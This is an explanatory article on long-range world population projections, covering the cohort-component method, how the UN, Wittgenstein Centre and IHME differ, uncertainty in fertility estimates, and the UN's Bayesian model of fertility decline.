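# Long-range population projections: probabilistic forecasts, scenarios and the assumptions behind their central figures

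## What a population projection is and who makes them

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will live in a country or the world at a future date, and how old they will be. Demographers start with the latest population estimate and work forward using assumptions about future births, deaths and migration. Governments use the results to plan schools and pensions, and climate researchers use them to estimate future emissions.

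The UN Population Division publishes the best-known projection. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle also publish figures for nearly every country up to 2100. Both project lower totals for 2100 than the UN does, IHME by about 1.4 billion people.

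### The cohort-component method

All three groups do the same bookkeeping, which demographers call the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period. The components are births, deaths and migration, since a population can change in no other way. The demographer divides the population by sex and age, and then goes through the same steps for every period of the projection:

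1. Move each group up to the next age, keeping only the share that survives.
2. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate at that age, and add up the births.
3. Divide the babies into boys and girls, and subtract those who die before the period ends.
4. Add the people who move in and subtract those who move out, again age by age.

The result is the starting population for the next period. With one-year steps, and leaving aside the refinement that some migrants die or give birth in the year they move, two lines of algebra hold nearly all of it:

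P(a+1, t+1) = P(a, t) × s(a, t) + M(a, t)

B(t) = sum over all ages a of W(a, t) × f(a, t)

P is the number of people aged a in year t, s is the share of them who survive the year, and M is arrivals minus departures. B is the number of births, W is the number of women at each age, and f is their birth rate.

A small invented country illustrates the steps. It has 400,000 girls and women under 25, 300,000 women aged 25 to 49, and 200,000 aged 50 to 74. The calculation leaves out men and boys. Each period lasts 25 years, so survivors move up one age group per period. Everyone in the youngest group survives to the middle group, 80 per cent of the middle group survive to the oldest, and nobody lives past 75. There is no migration. Each woman has two children between the ages of 25 and 49, and half of all babies are girls.

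In the first period, the 400,000 in the youngest group become the new middle group, and 240,000 of the 300,000 women in the old middle group survive into the oldest. The number of women of childbearing age therefore rises from 300,000 to 400,000, an average of 350,000. At two children each, they have 700,000 babies, of whom 350,000 are girls. In the second period, the middle group shrinks from 400,000 to 350,000, an average of 375,000, and these women have 375,000 girls. The last two columns repeat the calculation with 1.6 children per woman instead of two.

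| Women and girls (thousands) | Start | 2.0 children: after 25 years | 2.0 children: after 50 years | 1.6 children: after 25 years | 1.6 children: after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–24 | 400 | 350 | 375 | 280 | 272 |
| Aged 25–49 | 300 | 400 | 350 | 400 | 280 |
| Aged 50–74 | 200 | 240 | 320 | 240 | 320 |
| Total | 900 | 990 | 1,045 | 920 | 872 |

The two versions differ only in their birth rate. After 25 years, the lower rate has reduced only the youngest group, and the total population is 7 per cent smaller. After 50 years it is 17 per cent smaller, because the lower rate has reduced births in both periods. In the second period, the lower birth rate alone would cut the number of girls from 375,000 to 300,000. The number falls further, to 272,000, because fewer girls were born in the first period and so there are fewer mothers.

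Real projections use the same arithmetic with finer divisions. The UN works with single years of age and one-year steps, while the Wittgenstein Centre uses five-year steps. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the Centre's current figures, gives world totals for each step. The 200 countries it covers had 7,802 million people in 2020. With 670 million births and 324 million deaths over the next five years, the total reaches 8,149 million in 2025. Migration cancels out at world level. The population is projected to be 10,127 million in 2080 and then begin to fall, with 522 million births and 549 million deaths over the following five years.

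### Fertility, replacement and momentum

Demographers usually summarize a year's birth rates with the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at that year's rates. It is the sum of the birth rates at each year of age. If women average 0.10 births a year at ages 25 to 34, 0.05 at ages 20 to 24 and 35 to 39, and none at other ages, the TFR is 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5.

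The TFR describes a hypothetical woman, so changes in the timing of births affect it. If a generation puts off having children by a few years, the TFR drops while they wait, even if each woman eventually has as many children as her mother did. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, attribute much of Europe's fertility rise in the 2000s to a slowing of this delay.

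Replacement level is the TFR at which each generation replaces itself without migration. In the invented country it is exactly 2.0. In real countries with low mortality it is about 2.1, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can become mothers. Where many girls die young, it is higher. The UN Population Division puts the world's TFR at 2.3 in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and estimates that the TFR is below 2.1 in more than half of all countries and areas.

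A population does not stop growing as soon as its fertility reaches replacement. The invented country has replacement fertility, two children per woman, from the first day, yet it grows by 16 per cent in 50 years. If the calculation is continued, the population settles about 14 per cent above its starting size. The country starts with more girls than mothers, so the number of mothers rises as the girls grow up. This is population momentum, growth or decline that continues because of the present age structure.

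The same effect can also shrink a population. If the version with 1.6 children per woman returns to two after 50 years, the population still falls from 872,000 to 772,000 over the next 25 years, because the women of childbearing age are by then a small generation.

The UN Population Division attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the world's projected population increase up to 2054, to momentum, the growth that results from today's youthful age structure. It projects that the number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, which would increase births even if each woman had only enough children to replace herself.

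### Projection, forecast, scenario

Strictly speaking, a projection is a calculation of the population that would result if birth, death and migration rates took certain values. Unless the arithmetic is mistaken, it cannot be wrong, even if the actual rates turn out to be different. The makers of a forecast consider their assumed rates the most likely, so the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

A scenario is a projection worked out from stated assumptions. It has no probability attached and is not a claim about what will happen. Its makers may deliberately choose unlikely assumptions to see where they lead. One of the Wittgenstein Centre's scenarios, for example, combines poor schooling with high fertility, high mortality and little migration. The academic study *Long-term population projections* calculates what would follow if fertility stayed below replacement permanently. The world's population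 would exceed 2 billion for only about 400 years, a brief spike in human history, and four-fifths of all births, past and future, would already have happened.

A probabilistic projection consists of thousands of simulated futures, or trajectories, each with its own path of births and deaths. An event's estimated probability is the share of trajectories in which it happens. Using this method, the UN Population Division estimated an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak before 2100, up from about 30 per cent in its estimate ten years earlier. These probabilities account only for the factors the modellers allowed to vary, which a later section discusses.

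Producers do not use these terms consistently. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) says that the UN's figures are "projections, not predictions", and the UN calls its central path the medium scenario. Yet the UN's summary uses the language of a forecast when it says the population is "expected to continue growing" for another 50 or 60 years. IIASA's *Update of the human core of the SSPs* describes the medium scenario in its set as "the most likely path for each country". IHME is the most open about making a forecast. Its *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100* (2024) describes the reference forecast as the researchers' estimate of the most likely future, given their model and past relationships. It therefore seems fair to judge each institution's central projection as a forecast, whatever its label, and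 readers already use it as one.

### The main producers

The UN Population Division, part of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, has published estimates and projections of the world's population since 1951, and the 2024 edition is the twenty-eighth. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, that edition covers 237 countries and areas and draws on 1,910 censuses. UN agencies use the Division's figures for about a quarter of the indicators that track the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. A new edition normally comes out every two years, but in October 2026 the Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest.

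The Wittgenstein Centre for Demography and Global Human Capital is a joint venture of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the University of Vienna and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). It projects each country's population by level of schooling as well as age and sex. Its scenarios supply the population figures for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), storylines about the world's development that climate researchers use widely. Earlier versions of the projections came out in 2013 and 2018. The current version starts from 2020, and KC and colleagues described it in February 2024. IIASA's *Wittgenstein Centre Human Capital Data Explorer* holds the newest release, from September 2026, which covers 200 countries and seven scenarios.

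IHME is part of the University of Washington and is best known for the Global Burden of Disease study, a regularly updated estimate of what people in each country fall ill with and die of. Its population work grew out of its health research. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, *The Lancet*, July 2020) contains its world totals. In March 2024 IHME published new forecasts of fertility and births, but not new population totals. Its *Health forecasting* page still shows the 2020 figures, with a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064 and a fall to 8.79 billion by 2100.

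The US Census Bureau also keeps projections for more than 200 countries and areas and revises them a few at a time. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026) lists 25 that the Bureau updated on 5 November 2026, including Indonesia, Japan and the United States. KC and colleagues report that the Bureau's 2021 figures came to 10.7 billion people in 2100 even without the United States, more than any of the three central projections below.

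### The central projections compared

| | World population in 2050 (billions) | Peak (billions, year) | World population in 2100 (billions) | Global TFR in 2100 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Population Division, medium scenario | 9.64 | 10.29 in 2084 | 10.19 | about 1.8 | July 2024 |
| Wittgenstein Centre, medium scenario (SSP2) | 9.59 | 10.13 in 2080 | 9.88 | about 1.7 (2095–2100) | February 2024; data release September 2026 |
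| IHME, reference scenario | below 9.73 | 9.73 in 2064 | 8.79 | 1.59 | population July 2020; TFR March 2024 |

The UN figures given to two decimals come from *When will world population peak?* on Population Clock, an unofficial website that repeats them, and they agree with the rounded figures in the UN's own summary. The fertility column follows Ciganda and colleagues, who compare the three institutions. The Wittgenstein Centre's population figures come from the 2024 paper. They are consistent with IIASA's later *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (November 2026), in which the medium scenario's population falls 2.4 per cent between its peak and 2100, as in the table.

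In the IHME row, the population totals and the fertility rate come from two studies, four years apart. The rate of 1.59 children per woman was not used to produce the low total of 8.79 billion people, so it does not explain that total.

The UN and Wittgenstein Centre projections differ by only 0.05 billion in 2050 and by 0.3 billion in 2100. Projections can differ in their starting population, their method of calculation, or their assumed birth, death and migration rates. Comparing the UN's 2022 edition with the Wittgenstein Centre projection by KC and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the rates. KC and colleagues took their 2020 population, by age and sex, from that edition, and they calculate in the same way, except that they also divide the population by schooling to set the rates. The two projections stay close until about 2060. By 2100 the UN's 2022 figure is 10.355 billion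 and theirs is 9.885 billion, a gap of 470 million that almost certainly comes from the rates.

Nobody seriously disputes the accounting in long-range projections, and anyone with a spreadsheet can reproduce it. But the rates have to cover decades for which no data exist, and each institution chooses them in its own way. How good is the evidence for those choices, and how much would the totals change if the institutions had chosen differently?

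## Starting estimates, and why 2050 is less uncertain than 2100

Most people who will be alive in 2050 are already alive. KC and colleagues put births in the early 2020s at about 134 million a year. At that rate, 3.5 billion babies would be born between 2024 and 2050, and a little under 3.4 billion of them would still be alive in 2050. The UN's medium scenario has 9.64 billion people in 2050, so about 6.3 billion of them, or two-thirds, would have been alive in 2024. For 2100 the share is about an eighth, because only people aged 76 or older will have been alive in 2024.

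Today's women and girls will have the great majority of the babies born before 2050, since a girl born in 2024 will be only 26 that year. Forecasters therefore know roughly how many women of childbearing age there will be until then, and have to guess only how many children each will have. For the second half of the century, they have to guess the number of women as well.

### How much growth would happen anyway

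The UN Population Division runs a momentum scenario to isolate the growth caused by the present age structure. It sets fertility to replacement in every country at once, holds death rates at their current level and stops migration. The Division estimates that momentum will add 1.4 billion people by 2054, or 79 per cent of the projected increase, which implies a total increase of about 1.8 billion. The other 0.4 billion or so is the net effect of everything else, including longer lives and fertility above or below replacement.

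The remainder is small partly because opposite errors and trends offset each other. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that more than two-thirds of humanity live in countries with fertility below replacement. These countries pull the total down, while high-fertility countries, most of them in Africa, push it up. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts Africa's share of the world's population at 19 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in 2050. Applied to the UN totals, those shares imply that Africa gains about 0.9 billion people, two-thirds of the world's growth over the period. Many African countries also have the weakest birth statistics, so the 2050 forecast is less certain for Africa than for the world.

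### The spread in 2050 and in 2100

The gap between the UN and Wittgenstein Centre totals grows sixfold between 2050 and 2100, and by then IHME's total is far below both.

Even a large disagreement about fertility has a limited effect on population by mid-century. The IMF article gives a 2050 range from 8.9 billion people, with a TFR of 1.61, to more than 10 billion, with a TFR of 2.59. The totals differ by only a little over 11 per cent, although the fertility rates differ by almost one child per woman.

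However, the institutions' agreement about 2050 is weaker evidence than it looks. The Wittgenstein Centre took its starting population from the UN, and all three institutions draw on many of the same surveys and censuses. If those sources overstate recent births, all three projections for 2050 will be too high.

### Estimating births that nobody registers

Where birth registration is complete, as in South Korea, statisticians can calculate the TFR directly from the year's registered births. South Korea's TFR of around 0.8 is therefore not in doubt. Worldwide, however, governments register only about 77 per cent of births and include only about 63 per cent in the statistics they compile from those registers.

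Elsewhere, demographers rely heavily on surveys. Interviewers ask a sample of women when each of their children was born, and demographers calculate past birth rates from the answers. Women sometimes leave out children who died, and if they or the interviewers date a recent birth too early, current fertility looks lower than it is. To get enough births from a small sample, analysts usually average the rate over the three years before the interviews. The estimate is therefore out of date when it appears, and the next survey may be five years away.

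A census allows an indirect estimate of a past birth rate. Suppose a census finds 900,000 four-year-olds in a country where 90 per cent of babies survive to that age. About 1 million babies must have been born in that group's birth year, and dividing by the number of women at the time gives a birth rate. The weak points are the assumed survival rate and the count, since censuses tend to miss small children more often than adults.

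These sources often disagree. The UN Population Division checks them further by starting each country from a population for 1 January 1950 and moving it forward one year at a time, as its methodology report explains. An estimate of births in 2005 must therefore fit the number of children counted in a 2010 or 2015 census, after allowing for deaths and migration. In its 2022 edition, the Division also introduced probabilistic models for estimating fertility and mortality. It reassesses past values in every new edition, so its estimate of a country's fertility in 2015 can change years later.

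### Carrying doubt about the past into the future

In 2015 the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections. Their ranges reflected uncertainty about future fertility, but the model treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. Liu and Raftery proposed a way to correct this in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018), and published the final version in 2020.

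One method treats each country's true total fertility rate (TFR) in each past year as unknown. It models a figure from a survey or register as the true rate plus an error, and some kinds of source have larger errors than others. A computer draws thousands of combinations of past TFRs and model settings, favouring those that fit the data well. Each draw is one possible history of the country's fertility, and a simulated future continues from it. A country with good registers has nearly the same history in every draw. Where the evidence comes from a few conflicting surveys, the histories differ, so the simulated futures start from different points.

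Liu and Raftery found that the prediction intervals widened for countries that rely heavily on surveys. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (2022), which describes software for the method, reports that the new intervals also did better on data the model had not seen. The median of the simulated histories can serve as the estimate of past fertility, which leaves less to the judgement of individual UN analysts.

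The method handles noisy sources well, but it cannot detect a fall in fertility that began after the latest survey. If fertility has recently dropped faster than expected in many countries at once, the errors add up in the world total instead of cancelling.

### Where recent counts fall short of the UN's figures

Colombia is the most striking case. Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that the UN put births there at 705,000, while the national statistical agency counted 510,000. If the UN figure is right, the agency missed more than a quarter of births. Late registration can explain a few per cent, but hardly that much.

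The gap of 195,000 births matters greatly for Colombia, but the world has some 134 million births, so it changes the global TFR by only about 0.003. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) covers 37 countries that together recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. That is 1.2 per cent of the world's births, enough to lower the global TFR by about 0.03.

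Much of this shortfall is an early forecasting error rather than a wrong starting estimate. The UN's estimates stop at 1 January 2024, and later figures are projections. A 2025 birth count below the UN's figure therefore means that fertility fell faster than the UN expected, while a count below its figure for 2022 or 2023 means that the projection started from a wrong estimate.

### *Terra Incognita* and the claim that the world is below replacement

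*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in September, is the most prominent challenge to the UN's figures. Its main claims are that world fertility is probably already below replacement and that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

The familiar replacement level of 2.1 fits countries such as Britain, where parents have 1.06 boys for every girl and about 98 per cent of girls survive to childbearing age. That means 2.06 births for every girl born, and dividing by 0.98 gives 2.1. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put replacement for the world as a whole at about 2.2, because fewer girls survive in many poorer countries and boys make up a larger share of births in some.

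The UN's medium scenario has a global TFR of 2.23 in 2026. After adjusting for recent birth counts, two economists estimate no more than 2.19, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. They point to Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, where there were fewer births than the UN assumed, and suspect that the UN also overstates births in parts of Africa. Africa has about a third of the world's births, so if the estimates there were 5 per cent too high, the global TFR would be almost another 0.04 lower.

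Fernández-Villaverde has given different dates for when fertility falls below replacement. In an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, he named 2023 as the first year, and he later put the 2024 rate at 2.18. The paper gives 2026, with the caveat that the margin of error is larger than the few hundredths of a child at stake. Part of the apparent conflict with the UN comes from the choice of threshold. The UN's path falls below 2.1 around 2050, but at its current pace it would fall below 2.2 around 2030.

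The paper's other main result concerns the way fertility has fallen. The authors fitted a single-factor model to 236 countries from 1950 to 2023. In general form, such a model is:

TFR(i, t) = λ(i) × F(t) + g(i, t) + error

F is a factor common to all countries in year t, λ is the strength of country i's response to it, and g is the country's own trend. The common factor peaked in 1978 and has declined since. The model doesn't specify what this factor represents, though Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests it is the delayed spread of birth control. Today the country trends drive the decline in fertility. Of the 236 trends, 219 point downwards, and none is levelling off.

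This matters for the projections because fertility is now falling fastest outside the rich world, and among women with little money or schooling. The news report lists 2025 TFRs of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.52 in Brazil. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, including income, housing costs, childcare and women's education, can account for the pattern. They conjecture that modern societies, with their large organisations and formal credentials, make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

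The model is good evidence that the decline is widespread, but weaker evidence about where it will end. The data for 236 countries since 1950 include many values that demographers had to estimate from sparse surveys. The downward trend up to 2023 also cannot continue for ever, since fertility cannot fall below zero, so the modellers have to judge where it will stop. The mailing-list post *8/10/26* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces their estimates of a TFR near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and 1.8 only in very religious societies.

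### The case for the UN's estimates

The UN has good reasons not to accept each new birth count immediately. Recent counts are often provisional, and they rise as parents register births late. In China, many families hid births from officials under the one-child policy, and later censuses and school rolls included children missing from the original counts. An agency that had accepted those counts would have underestimated China's fertility.

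The UN's estimate of the current world TFR, about 2.25, is also in the middle of the published range, with other estimates running from 2.2 to 2.29. Some of the recent fall may reflect women postponing children, which would lower the TFR only temporarily. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves expect a small rebound for this reason.

These arguments work better for the world than for individual countries. They do not explain a gap as large as Colombia's, and they fit poorly with shortfalls in dozens of countries at once, some of which have good birth registers. Most likely, the UN's starting global TFR is a few hundredths too high, and its figures for some middle-income countries are probably wrong by much more.

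### What an error of 0.1 does to 2050 and 2100

Suppose the UN's TFR is 0.1 too high in 2024 and every later year, an error more than twice the gap between the UN and *Terra Incognita* in 2026. Spread over 35 childbearing years, this is 0.1 ÷ 35 births per woman per year. With about 2.1 billion women aged 15 to 49, the UN would be counting 6 million births a year that do not happen, or 156 million by 2050. Deaths among these children and births to the oldest of them would roughly cancel out. The population in 2050 would be about 9.48 billion instead of 9.64 billion, or 1.6 per cent lower.

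By 2100 the missing children's own children and grandchildren are missing too. The table divides the UN's 2100 population into blocks of about one generation. In the first block, births are 4.6 per cent too high. In the second, the error grows to 9.4 per cent because the birth rate is about 5 per cent too high and there are also too many mothers. The block sizes are approximate, and assume that births fall from about 135 million a year at mid-century to about 110 million in 2100.

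| Year of birth | Alive in 2100 in the UN projection (billions) | Births overstated by | Missing people (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 1.2 | 0% | 0 |
| 2024–2051 | 3.3 | 4.6% | 0.15 |
| 2052–2079 | 3.4 | 9.4% | 0.32 |
| 2080–2100 | 2.3 | 14.2% | 0.33 |
| Total | 10.2 | | 0.80 |

The same error removes 0.16 billion people in 2050 and 0.8 billion, or 8 per cent, in 2100. If the error shrinks steadily to zero by mid-century, it removes about 0.08 billion in 2050 and 0.2 billion in 2100. The UN's model is closer to this second case because it moves each country's fertility towards a long-run level, so a wrong starting value loses much of its influence over time.

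The calculation also shows that the starting estimate accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between the UN and *Terra Incognita*. In 2056, when Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak at 9 billion, the UN's medium scenario has roughly 9.8 billion people. Their starting TFR is 0.04 lower than the UN's. Even if that difference lasted the whole time, it would remove only about 0.08 billion people by 2056. The rest of the gap comes from the path that fertility takes after the starting year.

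The UN's low scenario supports the same conclusion. It uses the same starting estimate as the medium scenario but assumes lower fertility afterwards, by about half a child per woman in 2050. Its population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053, almost exactly where *Terra Incognita* puts the peak. The recent birth counts therefore matter less for the current level of fertility than for what they suggest about how fast it is falling. If countries such as Colombia and Thailand can drop to about one child per woman within a few years, the question is whether the UN's model allows for declines that fast.

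## How the UN model projects the decline from high to low fertility

In the UN's model, how fast a country's fertility falls depends mainly on how high it still is. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011) set out the method in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, and the UN has used versions of it since its 2010 edition. The method divides each country's history into three phases. In phase I, fertility is high, with no lasting fall. Phase II is the decline, and phase III is everything after it. Every country has now left phase I, so the projections need only phases II and III.

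Fixed rules determine when a country moves from one phase to the next. Phase II starts at the last peak in fertility, or before 1950 if the country's TFR has stayed below 5.5 since then. Phase III starts only once the TFR, averaged over five-year periods, has fallen below 2 and then risen twice in a row. The UN Population Division counted 39 countries or areas that had met this condition by 2023. Colombia, Thailand and South Korea are not among them, so the model still treats their fertility as declining.

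### The expected fall and the random term

During phase II, the model calculates each new TFR from the one before it:

next TFR = present TFR − expected fall + random term

The expected fall depends on the present TFR, written f below. In most past declines, fertility fell slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached two children. The model reproduces this hump with a double-logistic function, which subtracts one S-shaped curve from another:

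expected fall = d / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ3) × (f − Δ4 − Δ3/2))) − d / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ1) × (f − U + Δ1/2)))

Here U is the sum of the four Δ values. Each country has its own set of parameters:

| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| U | The TFR at which the decline begins, with the fall at about a tenth of its maximum |
| Δ1 | The stretch of TFR over which the decline speeds up, to more than 80 per cent of its maximum |
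| Δ2 | The stretch over which it runs at close to full speed |
| Δ3 | The stretch over which it slows down |
| Δ4 | The TFR at which the fall has shrunk back to a tenth of its maximum, between 1 and 2.5 |
| d | The largest possible fall, between 0.25 and 2.5 children per five years |

The model caps the expected fall in the total fertility rate (TFR) at 2.5 children per five-year period. This cap is based on China's experience, where the TFR once fell by about two children in five years. When the TFR is below 1, the expected fall is zero.

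Mozambique provides an example of one step. Its TFR was 5.11 in 2005–2010, the last period in Alkema and colleagues' data. The parameter values used here are illustrative, with d chosen to bring the result close to the published projection. If the decline began at 6.5, with Δ1 = 1, Δ2 = 2, Δ3 = 2, Δ4 = 1.5 and d = 0.35, the first fraction in the formula is 0.997 × d and the second is 0.020 × d, so the expected fall is 0.977 × 0.35 = 0.34. Without a random term, the next TFR is 4.77. A random term of +0.1 would make it 4.87, and the following step would start from that value.

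Repeating the step without random terms gives 4.42, 4.08, 3.74, 3.41, 3.10, 2.83 and finally 2.59 in 2045–2050. The published median for that period was 2.61. The UN's older method gave 2.41, and the US Census Bureau projected 3.2.

### Annual steps and sudden falls

Since its 2022 edition, the UN has projected fertility in one-year rather than five-year steps, so the limits on d are a fifth of what they were. In annual data, when fertility falls faster than expected in one year, it usually does so the next year too. The model therefore carries about 70 per cent of each deviation over to the following year, as *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* explains.

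The carry-over of deviations determines how the model handles a sudden drop at low fertility. Thailand had one of the fastest declines on record, with a maximum fall of about one child per woman in five years, or 0.2 a year. By the time its TFR reaches Δ4, the expected fall is only 0.02 a year. If the TFR then drops by 0.1 in a year, 0.08 of the drop is a deviation from the expected fall. Because 70 per cent of a deviation carries over from each year to the next, this one lowers the TFR by roughly another 0.19 over the following years, mostly within the first five. After that, the expected fall is small again.

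The model therefore allows for fast declines at low fertility, but it treats them largely as temporary. They have a lasting effect only through the parameters, which the UN re-estimates for each edition. A run of steep declines when fertility is already below two children per woman lowers a country's Δ4, although never below 1. The UN also does not let any simulated TFR go below 0.5.

The annual version also involved some judgement. In tests on Nigeria, switching to annual steps made projected fertility fall faster, and carrying deviations over from one year to the next slowed the decline. The developers then set a minimum size for the random term, which raised median projected fertility further. They preferred this setting partly because it fitted the survey data better and partly because it brought the result closer to the earlier five-year projection. The second reason is weaker because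 agreement with an older model is not evidence that either is right.

### How countries share information

In 2011 no country had more than 11 observed five-year falls in fertility, and many had far fewer. That is too few to estimate five parameters reliably, so the method uses a Bayesian hierarchical model. Each country has its own parameters, but the model assumes they come from a worldwide distribution, which it estimates from all countries together. The result for each country is in effect a weighted average of its own record and the world pattern.

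As a simplified example, suppose the maximum fall averages 0.6 children per five years across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.2. One country's data point to 0.3, but they are sparse, so the standard error is 0.4. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives the country's data a weight of 20 per cent, and the combined estimate is 0.54. Decades later, when the standard error has shrunk to 0.1, the weight is 80 per cent and the estimate is 0.36.

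For India, which has a long record, Alkema and colleagues estimated a maximum fall of about 0.4. For Mozambique, which had completed only a short part of its decline, the 95 per cent range was 0.3 to 0.8. Fertility takes more than twice as long to fall at 0.3 as at 0.8.

### From 250,000 curves to 2,000 futures

The UN estimates the parameters with the same kind of simulation it uses for past fertility, and each step yields one set of values for every country. For the 2024 edition, the UN Population Division ran ten simulations of 25,000 steps each, which produced 250,000 decline curves per country, and discarded the first 2,000 steps of each run. From these curves it calculated 2,000 trajectories per country, each with its own curve and random terms. When a trajectory has finished its decline, the phase III model moves it towards a long-run level, described in the next section.

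The medium scenario uses the mean of the 2,000 trajectories. The original software for the method, *bayesTFR* (Ševčíková, Alkema and Raftery, 2011), used the median instead, because a few extreme trajectories cannot shift it. The choice matters most for high-fertility countries. The paper on the annual version gives an example for Burkina Faso in which the median TFR in 2100 is 1.95, but a tenth of the trajectories are still above 3.3. On those figures, the mean would be roughly a quarter of a child higher than the median.

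### What the model takes for granted

The model does not group countries by region, because Alkema and colleagues found that neighbouring countries can differ greatly. Fertility fell quickly in Zimbabwe, for example, but slowly in Mozambique. As a result, the projection for an African country early in its decline relies heavily on data from Asia and Latin America, where most of the recent completed declines from high fertility took place. The calendar year does not matter either, so a country with four children per woman today gets the same kind of curve as one that had four in 1975.

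The model also assumes that every decline will eventually finish. Even at the lowest permitted d, 0.25 children per five years, fertility still falls from 5 to 2.5, though this takes more than 50 years. Random terms can delay the fall in individual trajectories, but no country's curve levels off at four children.

The UN Population Division acknowledges "an implicit assumption that the conditions facilitating fertility decline will persist". Fertility could fall faster than projected if girls' schooling and access to contraception improved more quickly than in the past, and more slowly if the uptake of contraception slowed or the desire for large families persisted. The UN model doesn't explicitly include any of these drivers, though other forecasters' models do.

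### Stalled declines in Africa

In some sub-Saharan African countries, fertility has stopped falling partway through the decline. Researchers first reported such stalls in Ghana and Kenya in the early 2000s, and have since reported them in as many as 20 African countries. Schoumaker (2019), in *Stalls in Fertility Transitions in sub‐Saharan Africa*, checked these reports using several data sources and methods. He found unambiguous evidence of a stall in Namibia and Zimbabwe, very strong evidence in Congo, Kenya and Zambia, and fairly strong evidence in Cameroon. He found moderate evidence in six more countries, including Nigeria and Tanzania, but did not place Ghana in any of these groups.

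Survey errors probably account for many of the other reported stalls. If one survey misses some recent births and the next does not, fertility can seem to have stopped falling when it has not. *Caught in Transit*, a 2025 conference paper, allows for such errors and finds that many of the stalls reported in the region probably did not happen. It also identifies stalls or reversals in every region of the world since 1950, so they are not unique to Africa.

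Kebede, Goujon and Lutz (2019), in *Stalls in Africa's fertility decline partly result from disruptions in female education*, trace stalls in Africa's fertility decline partly to earlier interruptions in girls' schooling. If that is right, fertility should start falling again once better-educated women reach childbearing age, much as the model assumes. But Sanchez Paez and Schoumaker (2026), in *Fertility Transition Across Subnational Areas of Sub-Saharan Africa*, find that in nearly all the areas they studied, the main limit on births is the period of low fertility after a birth, which breastfeeding prolongs, while contraceptive use remains low. If that period gets shorter and contraception does not make up the difference, stalls could last longer or new ones could begin.

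### A curve learned from the data

*Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model* (Susmann and Alkema, 2023) tests whether the fixed hump is part of the problem. It replaces the double-logistic function with a B-spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined at points called knots. The data determine the curve's shape, so it can have two humps or show the decline speeding up late. The model still shares information across countries worldwide and assumes that the expected fall never turns into a rise.

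Zambia shows why the shape of the curve might matter. Its fertility decline had one of the better-documented stalls but has sped up in recent years. The median double-logistic curve misses this acceleration, while the spline follows it more closely and therefore gives Zambia a lower median projection, as it does for Angola. For Afghanistan, the spline projects a slower decline than the double-logistic curve, and for Cameroon, Chad and Congo the two medians are almost the same.

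Susmann and Alkema compared the models' accuracy by fitting both to data from before a cut-off year and checking them against each country's latest estimate in the UN's 2019 edition. The table gives results for the four-knot version, which they chose for their main projections. The typical error is the median absolute error in children per woman, and the width is the width of the 80 per cent prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time.

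| Data from before | Typical error, UN curve | Typical error, learned curve | Interval width, UN curve | Interval width, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 2008 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 2013 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Susmann and Alkema say that the learned curve generally has lower errors, but these figures support that only for the longest forecasts. For 2008 the two curves have about the same errors, and for 2013 the UN curve is better. They also used these tests to help choose the number of knots, which gives their model a slight advantage.

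In the 2003 test, fertility in African countries was a median of 0.31 children per woman higher than the UN curve had projected. It was above the 80 per cent interval in 19 per cent of these countries and below it in none, when about 10 per cent should fall on each side. The learned curve reduced the median error to 0.21 and the share above the interval to 12 per cent. Two-thirds of the median error therefore remained even though the curve's shape was no longer fixed in advance. Much of this remaining error probably arises because both models use faster declines elsewhere to predict Africa's.

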